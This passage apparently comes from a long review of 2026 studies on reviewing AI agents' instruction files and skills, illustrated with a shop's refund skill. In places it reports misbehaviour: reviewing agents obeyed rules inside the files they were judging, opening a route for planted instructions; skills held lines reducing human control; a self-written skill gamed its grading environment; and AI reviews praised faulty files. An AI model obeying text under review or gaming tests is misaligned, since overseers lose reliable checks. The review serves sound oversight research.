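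Ghimire and Damian also tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. An automated check can detect this kind of mismatch, but it can't determine whether to change the rule or the code, because the rule may be a mistake or may describe a design that the team is still working towards.

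The same difficulty arises when two instruction files disagree. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 386 pairs of corresponding sections from projects with more than one such file and found divergent guidance in 16.1% of them. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md instructs agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Someone who knows the project has to say which is right, or whether the team wants both.

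Mistakes like these can affect the agent's work. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an outdated rule to store amounts of money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. Agents followed the rule even though the existing code used whole cents.

### Who writes the changes and how they arrive

Yang, He and Zhou collected 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 GitHub repositories. Each pull request changed at least one instruction file and had at least one comment from an account other than the author's. Every repository had more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow.

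About a third of the pull requests (963) openly involved AI. An AI agent or bot submitted 368 of them, another 403 carried a marker that tools such as Claude Code add to their work, and the author mentioned using AI in the other 192. The true share is probably higher, since people can use AI without saying so. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly found the signature of an AI agent or other bot on 37.6% of the commits that revised skills.

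In 69% of the pull requests, reviewers saw the instructions alongside changes to other files, typically about four, and most of these bundles included code. In 67%, the changes to instructions were all additions, usually a new file, so the reviewer had no earlier version to compare. The manager who reviews rule 4 can at least see it next to three rules that a person wrote, but someone who receives a whole new skill has to judge every line from scratch.

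### How many changes get a substantive review

A review is substantive if it raises at least one real point about the content of a change. The table shows how the 2,870 pull requests narrow down to those that received a substantive review.

| What happened to the instruction file | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the author reviewed any part of the pull request | 721 | 25.1% |
| Reviewers commented only on other parts | 949 | 33.1% |
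| Reviewers commented on the instructions but raised no real point | 408 | 14.2% |
| Reviewers raised at least one real point about the instructions | 792 | 27.6% |

The researchers didn't count automatic messages, such as a bot's notice that its review had failed, which is why the first row isn't empty. A study that counted any comment as a review would treat the 949 pull requests in the second row as reviewed. Many of them mixed instructions with code, and the reviewers discussed the code.

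The instruction file received a comment in 1,200 pull requests. Of the comments written by people, 73.9% were substantive, and most of the rest were approvals such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). AI comments were substantive 57.4% of the time, and most of the others summarized the change file by file without judging it. If the shop's manager saw such a summary under rule 4, they might assume that the rule had passed a check.

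AI reviewers did reach the instruction file more often than people did.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Pull requests | Commented on the instructions | Raised a real point about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 882 | 47% | 27% |
| AI only | 484 | 70% | 40% |
| People and AI | 530 | 84% | 67% |

This may be because AI reviewers go through every file while people concentrate on the code. The last row doesn't prove that adding an AI reviewer improves a review, since projects that use both kinds of reviewer may be more careful anyway.

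The 27.6% is probably too high for instruction changes in general. The collection leaves out pull requests that drew no outside comment at all, as well as changes that developers made without a pull request. Yang, He and Zhou cite earlier research in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments. If that were also true of instruction changes, the share with a substantive review would be

(1 − 0.647) × 0.276 ≈ 0.10

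or about one in ten. This is only a rough guide, because the earlier research covered other kinds of change. Some reviewers may also have read the instructions carefully, found nothing wrong and left no comment.

An instruction file that isn't properly reviewed at first may not be reviewed later. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the instruction files whose history they analysed. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) tracked 142 skills through their revisions, looking for departures from published advice on writing skills, such as a missing example or validation step. Developers seldom removed these defects once a skill had them.

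### Sixteen kinds of fault

Yang, He and Zhou sorted the substantive comments into 16 categories. The sorters couldn't see whether a person or an AI system had written a comment. They agreed closely on whether a comment raised a real point, and somewhat less on which category it belonged to. The percentages below are shares of all comments on instruction files, 2,687 by people and 2,042 by AI reviewers.

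| Fault | Example from a real review | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | The file doesn't list what a security test requires | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Factual error | A command does more than the file says | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Trivial content | A section only lists the project's dependencies | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Doesn't work as written | A link has the wrong capital letters | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Too vague | The file uses a category that the agent may not recognise | 4.6% | 3.6% |
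| Inconsistency | The file and the project's settings name different software versions | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Unwarranted rule | The maintainers may not want agents to use a feature | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Wrong place | General advice is in files for particular editors | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Wrong loading | A rule always loads but should load on demand | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Formatting or spelling | "Multiple" has a typing error | 2.8% | 19.0% |
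| Out of date | The file warns of a problem that a later change solved | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Repetition | Set-up steps are already in the guide for contributors | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Security | The agent could read a file of passwords | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Invented content | The file mentions a folder that the project doesn't have | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Wrong audience | The advice is for a human maintainer | 1.2% | 0.3% |
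| Wrong mechanism | A style-checking program already does what the rule asks | 0.8% | 0.1% |

AI reviewers commented more often than people on formatting, inconsistencies and broken commands, which they can find by comparing the text with material available to them. People commented more often on faults that require knowing what the project needs or intends. They raised factual errors, such as the one in Rule 4, about three times as often as AI reviewers did, and missing content, such as the skill's omission of recalled goods, between four and five times as often.

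These percentages are shares of comments, so they don't show how many faults of each kind reviewers missed. An AI reviewer that leaves dozens of remarks on formatting lowers its percentage for everything else. People and AI reviewers also often commented on different pull requests. But both reviewed 139 pull requests that contained AI-written instructions, and in 109 of these (78%) a person raised a real point that the AI reviewer had missed. That figure doesn't count cases where the AI reviewer caught something people had missed.

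In code review, too, AI comments cover a narrower range than human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, whereas people also asked questions and explained things to each other. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI suggested.

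Fewer than one in fifty comments from either group mentioned security. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) reports that about one in seventeen English-language public skills contains a line that reduces human control over the agent.

### Testing three AI reviewers on human findings

An AI reviewer might be able to find faults that it doesn't usually mention. To test this, Yang, He and Zhou made an answer key of 1,912 points that people had raised in 446 of the pull requests. They checked each point against the project, the discussion and what the author did in response before using it, and dropped only about 1% as wrong.

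They then ran three products in their standard review mode: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each product received the full repository before and after the change, and the pull request's title and description. The researchers turned off web access and removed later history so the products couldn't look up what people had said. Human judges gave credit for a point only if they could quote a passage of the AI review that raised the same concern.

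| Fault | Points in the key | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Factual error | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Trivial content | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't work as written | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Unwarranted rule | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Invented content | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 kinds | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Together, the three products found 132 of the points, or 6.9%. In 347 of the 446 pull requests, none of the products found any of the points that people had raised.

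Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the points that all three products missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught, so the missed points weren't mainly trivial. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had treated an author's response as one sign that a point was valid.

AI reviews sometimes made a faulty file look better. A person pointed out that one instruction file referred to a directory the project no longer had, while OpenCode listed the file's description of the folders among its strengths. Yang, He and Zhou also saw reviewing agents load the file under review as their own instructions and, in several cases, obey the rules they were supposed to judge. A dishonest writer could use this to address the reviewer directly in the file.

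### How much the 3.9% means

The test doesn't establish Yang, He and Zhou's conclusion that the task limits AI reviewers' performance and the choice of model matters little, because the answer key contained only what people had said. An AI reviewer got no credit for finding a real fault that everyone else had overlooked. The test also doesn't measure what share of all the faults people found.

It also lacks a comparison with a second person. In most of Porter and colleagues' inspection teams, no two people had found the same fault while preparing. So if two programmers reviewed the same instruction file, one might find only a small part of what the other found, although probably more than 3.9%. Without knowing how much two programmers' findings overlap, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the reviewers being AI systems.

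Whether a statement is correct can also depend on the date. The paper says Codex and Claude Code invented a fact when they called Java 25 the latest version of the programming language with long-term support. A person had confirmed that the file correctly named Java 21. But Java 25 was released with long-term support in September 2025, so the two products may have checked an old file against newer facts.

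The products may have been able to do more than they did. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters. Nearly half of the pull requests in the full collection also contained code, which may have taken up much of the reviewers' attention. *From Anatomy to Smells* instead asked a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, yes-or-no questions, each about one named defect. On 53 skills that people had already labelled, the model found about 78% of the defects, and about 79% of the defects it reported were real. But these defects were departures from writing advice, and some were so common that always answering "yes" would have scored well. It is harder to settle whether a rule is true with this kind of question.

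AI reviewers of code have also improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a different team, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), built the benchmark CRBugBench from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. A reviewer gets credit if one of its first five comments identifies the bug. The best score on public projects rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, five months later. Scores were as much as 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to know about the project to confirm a bug. Rule 4 also requires knowledge of the project, so progress on public code may carry over only partly to instructions.

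Results on code still vary a lot from test to test. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, Google's reviewer, found only 8.1%, although the benchmark rated its comments useful 78.0% of the time. A manager who judges an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could therefore trust one that misses most defects.

The 3.9% figure is good evidence that the standard AI review of early to mid-2026 was no substitute for a person who knew the project, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a newer model could do if given specific questions and the shop's policy.

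### Detailed accounts and AI overseers

An AI reviewer may also receive the writing agent's description of its own checks, like the note the agent might attach to rule 4. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a confident description has an effect on the reviewer other than the carelessness one might expect.

The researchers built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In each task, a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and an assistant recommended one. The restaurant met either every criterion or all but one. When it failed one, the evidence always included the review that showed the failure. Five language models acted as overseers and accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work, from none to a step-by-step report in which the assistant claimed to have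 re-examined the criterion in question. They also varied whether each review came with the name of the restaurant it described.

Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the account was. But when the reviews had no restaurant names, the overseers also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations without an account and 60% with a detailed one. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the overall accuracy was

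without an account: (0.99 + 0.61) ÷ 2 = 0.80

with a detailed account: (1.00 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.70

The drop in accuracy came entirely from rejecting good work. This may be because a account that claims more gives the overseer more to verify, and some models treat anything they can't confirm as wrong. Adding the restaurant names cut the false rejections sharply, but in three of the models they still rose as the accounts became more detailed. When the names were missing, the worst affected model, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Its confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. The two Claude Opus models changed much less.

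Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, a detailed account would prevent about 7 missed errors and add about 105 false rejections. The extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. At the shop, the false rejections would go back to the manager, who would have less time to look into rule 4.

The experiment doesn't show that an AI overseer would catch rule 4, because its overseers could always see the evidence that exposed the mistake. Rule 4, the agent's note and the record of the kettle case are all consistent with each other, so comparing them wouldn't expose the problem.

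### AI help for human reviewers

AI could also support the manager instead of replacing them. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one without help and another starting from a review written by GPT-4.

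When developers had an AI review, they mostly commented on the lines it mentioned, whereas the reviews they wrote without help covered a wider variety of lines. They kept most of the issues GPT-4 had raised and reported more minor issues in total. But with or without the AI review, they found a median of 50% of the planted faults, which independent developers had rated as the more serious issues. The AI reviews had already identified 42% of those faults on average, so developers added little to what the AI had found. The AI reviews didn't save time either, because developers had to check each AI comment against the code.

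In a third condition, the developers received a review that identified every planted fault and that they believed AI had written. They usually kept all of its points but still didn't save time. This suggests that a much better AI reviewer would improve the result without necessarily making the manager's job quicker. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 42% figure is out of date. AI reviews may still steer people's attention, and Tufano and colleagues suggest showing them only after people have written their own comments.

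*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with newer models. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each item, and the majority answer counted. In one condition, a Claude Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers with reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. People became more accurate on items the model got right by itself, but their accuracy on items it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The study didn't assign people to conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed.

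AI help worked better in a task with clear requirements and evidence to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. They used about 55 pages of documents to decide whether each case met seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews, chosen at random, went to students with an AI assistant, which gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passages that supported it.

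Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The published figures imply they found about 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for students without it, although most of that difference came from a single requirement. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though some followed wrong recommendations. The biggest gains came where the facts were spread over many pages, since checking a quotation is quicker than finding it.

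*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) partly explains this. In its mathematical model, the value of AI help depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's own, and on how much weight the person gives it. The manager can already read rule 4, so a second opinion on its wording would add little, but a passage from the refund policy could add a lot.

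Buying a review tool may not be enough to keep up with pull requests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for reviews didn't report less difficulty keeping up. They found it more useful when the company set aside resources for review, when authors did more of the checking before submitting a change, and when reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

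For the refund skill, the shop could have a tool quote the part of its written policy that supports each rule. The tool would find nothing to quote for rule 4, and the manager could then ask the staff member who granted the kettle refund why they did so.

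## Whether the text shows what the agent will do

The manager could read, understand and remember all four refund rules and still not know what the agent will do. Premise 2 is that the text affects the agent's behaviour in the way a reader would expect. The table shows four kinds of mismatch between the text and good behaviour.

| Gap | Example from the refund skill |
|---|---|
| The agent ignores a rule | At the end of a long chat, a customer returns a $350 coffee machine. The agent refunds it without involving staff, despite rule 3. |
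| The agent reads a rule differently from a person | A customer returns three $90 lamps from one order. The manager sees a $270 refund, which needs staff. The agent sees three refunds of $90. |
| The agent follows a rule that is false or out of date | The agent gives a customer of three years a refund on day 45 because of rule 4. |
| The agent's behaviour depends on something the text leaves out | A customer has a broken vase but no camera. Rule 2 requires a photo and no rule covers this case, so the agent falls back on habits from its training. |

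A false policy such as rule 4 is unusual because the manager can predict the behaviour correctly, yet the behaviour is still wrong. A false statement of fact can make the prediction fail. If the skill directs the agent to a refund form that the shop has since replaced, the manager will expect the agent to use the form, but the agent will have to improvise.

### How reliably agents follow one simple rule

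Instruction adherence is how reliably a model follows its written instructions. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured it with an unambiguous rule. The rule, written in a context file, required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". A program then checked each of the 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions.

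McMillan varied four features of the files, all of which programmers often worry about. To create a contradiction, McMillan used a second file with an instruction never to put such comments inside a function. The table gives the results for the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
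| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the data favoured no effect within the range tested, though results might differ for a 5,000-line file. For position and number of files, the data ruled out only differences of more than about six percentage points.

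The rule clearly had an effect, since agents without a context file added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. But agents with the file still left the comment out about a third of the time, and a reader could not tell from the text when they would. The task and the model affected adherence more than the layout of the file did. Adherence was 84.4% when the task was to build a button and 45.1% when it was to reorganise a sidebar. With an identical file, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule 54.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet.

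Adherence also fell as a session went on. With each further function, the odds that the agent would add the comment dropped by about 5.6%. If an agent starts with odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance, then ten functions later its odds are

2 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 1.12

which is a chance of about 53%. The real decline was less regular than this. One of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline, and in sessions with an omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it, so it needs replication.

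In about a tenth of the sessions, the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, but 28% of its functions in those sessions still lacked the comment. An agent's assurance that it has understood a rule is therefore a weak guarantee that it will follow it.

These percentages shouldn't carry over to refunds. The comment didn't affect whether the code worked, and an agent may take more care over a rule about money. But rule 3 is harder to apply, since the agent has to work out the total first. Newer models may also be more reliable. McMillan wrote the files for the experiment, so the results don't show how agents treat notes they have written themselves.

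### How reliably agents use a whole skill

A skill adds another step, because the agent sees only its name and description until it decides to open it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, tested this with 79 real skills, mostly from public GitHub projects, and 177 tasks. They scored each run from 0 to 1:

score = *T* × (0.7 × *C* + 0.3 × *B*)

*T* is 1 if the agent opened the right skill and 0 if it didn't. *C* is the weighted share of the required steps the agent carried out, and *B* is the share of the skill's prohibitions it respected. An agent that opens the right skill, carries out three of four equally important steps and breaks no prohibitions scores 0.825. An agent that never opens the skill scores 0, even if it does the job well.

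GPT-5.5 running in Claude Code scored highest of the eight models, with an average of 0.613. It opened the right skill 97% of the time, so it lost most of its points after that step. No model completed more than 64% of the required steps on average, even when it had opened the skill. Models generally obeyed prohibitions more often than they completed procedures.

The figures somewhat understate how well agents follow skills, because Han and colleagues dropped any requirement that a strong model would have met without the skill. But nobody needs a skill for those requirements. The shop needs rule 3 because an agent wouldn't guess the $200 limit.

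The program around the model also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 65% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 opened it almost every time in both, but completed 63% of the steps in Claude Code and only 49% in Codex. Someone who reads only the skill cannot predict either difference. When Han and colleagues put the whole skill into the context from the start, models recognised more often that it applied but followed it hardly any better.

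Following a skill only partly can be worse than not having it. The researchers took 779 runs in which the agent opened the right skill and compared each with the same model's work on the same task without any skills. Agents that scored below about 0.5 for following the skill did worse with it than without it. One explanation is that they committed to a prescribed tool or format and then didn't see it through. A manager may therefore approve a sound procedure that the agent will carry out badly.

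### Rules that the facts contradict

Ghimire and Damian found that 18% of rules about program structure were already broken on the day someone wrote them. This is a lower bound, because the checking program missed some violations. The violations were usually in older code, although the rules read as if the code already followed them.

Mismatches between instructions and code matter more for agents than for people. A new programmer who can't find a folder that the instructions mention will probably ask a colleague, but an agent loads the same instructions in every session and may act on them without asking. When a rule and the code disagree, the agent could follow either one, and someone who reads only the rule would not know that there is a conflict.

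Ghimire and Damian also compared how often people and agents later broke the rules. Commits with signs of an agent's involvement broke a rule 0.29% of the time, and other commits 0.16%. But this comparison rests on only 14 violations, so the difference could easily be chance.

The files in the study had a median of only 67 days of history and may become less accurate with age. Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Treude and Baltes that found that 23.0% of 356 projects had references to code that no longer existed. Checking for a missing file is easy, but the shop's rule 1 would be harder to check because its text would stay the same if the returns period changed to 60 days.

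### Whether readers can spot a useful instruction

An instruction can also be clear, true and obeyed without helping. The evidence on context files is mixed. McMillan summarizes a study by Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich, which found that AGENTS.md files raised the cost of running an agent by over 20% and tended to lower its success rate on real Python tasks. Ghimire and Damian report that agents in the same study followed explicit instructions well but did not benefit from project overviews. Overviews are the kind of passage a reviewer would approve. Ghimire and Damian also cite another study, which found that AGENTS.md files made agents faster.

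*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Xing Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents gained about as much from random rule files as from carefully chosen ones, according to Guo, Chen and colleagues' summary in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. If this holds widely, a reader who judges a file by the quality of its advice may learn little about how the file will affect the agent.

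Skills have a better record, at least when people write them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent program on 87 tasks, with and without skills chosen by people who knew the field. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, for example by prescribing a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked.

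For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session inspected the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. A fresh session then tried the task with that skill.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Skills chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
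| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored about 10 points lower with the self-written skills than with no skills. The difference was 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite.

Bad advice in the self-written skills explains only part of this result. Li and colleagues examined twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the agent never mentioned or opened the skill it had written. In Claude Code, the skill-writing session sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task.

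Agents did use one self-written skill, for calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan. It contained a warning, described as a "critical gotcha", that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and a script that converted them. Agents in two later runs used the script without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The skill written by people contained the opposite warning. Both warnings were confident, and a manager comparing them could not tell from the wording which was right. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

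AI judges may not help much if they give most skills the same score. In *SkillCenter* (2026), GPT-5.2 rated 114,565 skills from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy and similar qualities, and gave 82.1% of them a 4. Most of those skills may well be decent, but a manager can't use the score to choose between two that both got a 4.

People can also misjudge a change after seeing it work. *SkillLens* (2026) describes a small user study in which people revised skills and ran the new versions. Several participants without the study's diagnostic tool kept a change because of a narrow improvement. Participants with the tool checked other affected cases first, although the study doesn't show that their final versions were better.

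### Whether a reader would notice what thirty rewrites removed

Guo and colleagues had six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, each rewrite a set of expert skills thirty times without any feedback. For each rewrite, the model saw only the current text, a one-sentence topic and an instruction to identify problems and improve the skill. The same model then used the result on the SkillsBench tasks. The average pass rate fell from 40.2% to 25.7% after thirty rewrites, a drop of 14.6 points. It had already fallen by 7.1 points after one rewrite and 10.9 after five.

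Guo and colleagues split the skills into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, to find out what had been lost. They also had each model write ten skills from the topic alone. An item that appeared in none of the ten was probably something the expert knew and the model wouldn't have thought of. Across three benchmarks, 23.1% of these items survived thirty rewrites, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten. The rewriting gradually replaced the expert's particular knowledge with what the model would have written anyway.

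On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items that the model wouldn't have written recovered 8.8 points, and restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4.

The test closest to the refund skill used written customer service policies for an airline and a shop. After thirty rewrites, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6% to 18.9%.

A manager who sees only the latest version probably wouldn't notice these losses. Of the lost items that the model wouldn't have written, 53% had disappeared completely, and a missing rule leaves no gap in the text. Another 29% survived in a weaker form. For example, Rule 3 might become "Involve a colleague in larger refunds where appropriate", which sounds reasonable but no longer contains the $200 limit. The new version might even seem more polished than the old one.

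A diff against the original would show the loss along with many other changes. The average skill in the SkillsBench part of the study had 76 items. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the published percentages imply that about 47 of them were missing, weakened or changed by the end, and the diff would also show any harmless rewording. The manager would have to work out which changes mattered.

An edit's appearance wouldn't show how much it affects the agent's performance. In an experiment with two models, Guo and colleagues deleted about a quarter of each original skill in two ways. Deleting items that the model wouldn't have written lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points. Deleting the same number of words from the other items raised it by 0.6 points. The two deletions would look about equally serious in a diff. An expert in the subject might tell them apart, but the researchers didn't test human readers.

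Most skills will never go through thirty blind rewrites, but the first rewrite did nearly half the damage. Some products also edit skills without testing the changes. Guo and colleagues note that Hermes Agent, which writes and revises its own skills, doesn't test its edits by default.

The researchers also found a way to improve a skill without rewriting it. A program marked the items that the model wouldn't have written, and the agent was given a note to pay them particular attention. The pass rate rose by 4.8 points on average, which suggests that agents had been overlooking some of the expert's advice. The same marks could show a human reviewer which lines are most worth protecting, but nobody has tested that.

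### Self-written instructions that do help

Some agents do benefit from their own notes. The ACE playbook, for example, clearly raised scores on AppWorld's simulated chores. The difference is that ACE had evidence about how its attempts went. Guo and colleagues list it among the systems that learn from task scores or the results of their actions.

Other systems use feedback to decide what to keep. SkillOpt and MetaSkill-Evolve accept a rewritten skill only if it is supported by a checking program, validation tasks or feedback from the agent's environment. SelfEvoSkill compares runs with and without the skill. According to Jiang and colleagues, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, treats a solution as a candidate skill only after succeeding at the task. Voyager's skills are program code, so they are weaker evidence about skills written in prose.

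Revising a skill in response to feedback doesn't always improve it either. In a side experiment from SkillLearnBench, cited by Guo and colleagues, agents revised their skills after running them, and accuracy rose at first but fell within four rounds. The clearest success for a self-written skill in Li and colleagues' audit was also misleading. The agent had written the skill inside the environment used for grading, and the skill listed the exact parts of the app that the test would check, so it gave the agent the answers to that task but little that would help with the next.

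A reader cannot tell from the wording of rule 4 whether the agent tried it on a hundred cases or generalised from the single case of the kettle. If the shop had tried it on a hundred cases and judged the results by five-star ratings, rule 4 would have passed.

### What reading can establish

Reading an agent's instructions is a better way to find a problem than to rule one out. McMillan's agents added the unusual comment about two times in three when a file contained an instruction to do so, and never without one. So when the manager finds rule 4, they can reasonably expect more late refunds for long-standing customers, even if the agent doesn't always follow it. The manager can delete the rule without knowing exactly how often the agent follows it.

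It is much harder to conclude from a good rule that the agent will behave well. Rule 3 is clear and correct, but its presence in the file doesn't show that staff approve every refund above $200. If the agent followed it 95% of the time and handled 200 such refunds a month, ten would go out without approval. The absence of a bad rule shows even less, because an agent can give late refunds out of habit, through another skill, or because it misread rule 1.

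So premise 2 is only partly true. The text influences what the agent does, often strongly, but how strongly depends on the task, the model, the program around it and how long the session has lasted. The manager can't learn any of these from reading the skill, and would have to watch what the agent does with the next $350 coffee machine.

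## Shorter, itemised and versioned instructions

The shop can keep relying on human readers but change what they read. It can limit the length of its files, split edits into smaller pieces, store each rule as a separate item with its own history, and require someone to approve each edit before it takes effect. None of this fixes the problem with premise 1, because tidier text doesn't show readers the lessons the agent stores elsewhere.

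### Length limits

A length limit addresses premise 4, since a reviewer with half an hour needs a text that can be checked in that time. Anthropic publishes length limits for three kinds of file. The limit for skills is in *Skill authoring best practices*, and the other two are in the Claude Code documentation.

| File | Limit | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | 200 lines | Claude Code displays a warning but still loads the file |
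| Body of SKILL.md | 500 lines | The author should move detail into separate files |
| MEMORY.md, the index of Claude's own notes | 200 lines or 25 KB | Claude Code leaves out the rest at the start of a session and tells Claude to shorten the index |

Anthropic justifies these limits by warning that longer context files take up room and make Claude follow them less reliably. McMillan found no such drop in reliability between 25 and 500 lines, so a 200-line limit may help the manager more than the agent.

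The length limit for skills moves text into other files instead of removing it, so an auditor has just as much to read. Anthropic advises linking every extra file directly from SKILL.md, because Claude may read only the beginning of a file it reaches through another one. This also lets reviewers find all the files from one page.

Whether shortening instructions hurts performance depends on what the author cuts. Zhang and colleagues' playbook worked as well with a limit of 10,000 tokens as with 100,000. Guo and colleagues found that agents did worse when expert knowledge that a model wouldn't have written was removed, but not when the same number of words was cut from the rest. A command in Claude Code similarly proposes cutting what Claude can work out from a project's code, such as lists of folders, and keeping pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions. By that standard, the $200 limit in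 rule 3 should stay.

### Guidelines that ask for more text

Skill files are rarely too long by the standards of most published advice. *From Anatomy to Smells*, published in July 2026, checked 238 popular skills, each from a different project, against 26 recommendations collected from 29 online guides. All but one of the SKILL.md files broke at least one recommendation, and the average file broke 10.5. Only one file exceeded the 5,000 words that the guides allow.

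Twenty of the 26 possible breaches are omissions. In 94% of the files, nothing discouraged the agent from making excuses to skip a required step, while 77% gave it no way to ask a person for help and 69% had no step for checking the result. By the published figures, about seven of the average file's 10.5 breaches are missing passages. The median public skill is 687 words long, so if each missing passage took 50 words, a skill of that length would grow by about half. A team that followed all the advice would therefore give its reviewers more to read, although some additions, such as examples, would help them understand the rest.

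Developers seldom corrected the breaches later. Among the 142 files that had changed since their creation, the share with each kind of breach stayed about the same once all 142 existed. Most kinds became more common between October 2025 and June 2026, but developers were still creating some of the files during that time.

The study didn't measure whether any of these breaches make agents perform worse, and none of the 26 checks tests whether a rule is true.

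### Splitting a large change

Splitting changes is also meant to address premise 4. Most of the pull requests that Yang, He and Zhou studied changed other files as well as instructions, so reviewers often have to consider several unrelated things at once. The shop could require a separate pull request for each purpose.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. The participants first practised by adding three features to a small arcade game. They then all reviewed the same two changes to the game, a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code. A randomly chosen half received both changes in one pull request, and the others received them in two.

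People who reviewed the split changes reported fewer false positives and looked up more of the surrounding code, but they didn't find more real defects or understand the reasons for the changes any better. With only 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students completed review tasks better with split changes and took about as long.

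The result need not conflict with Baum and colleagues' finding that reviewers catch a larger share of faults in small changes, because everyone in di Biase and colleagues' experiment had the same total amount to review, however the researchers had divided it. Similarly, a manager who receives a 2,000-word update in ten parts still has 2,000 words to review. Splitting the update should save the manager some time on false alarms, but the evidence doesn't show that they would find more faults. It doesn't affect the agent's performance, because the final text is the same.

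### Contracts that experience can refute

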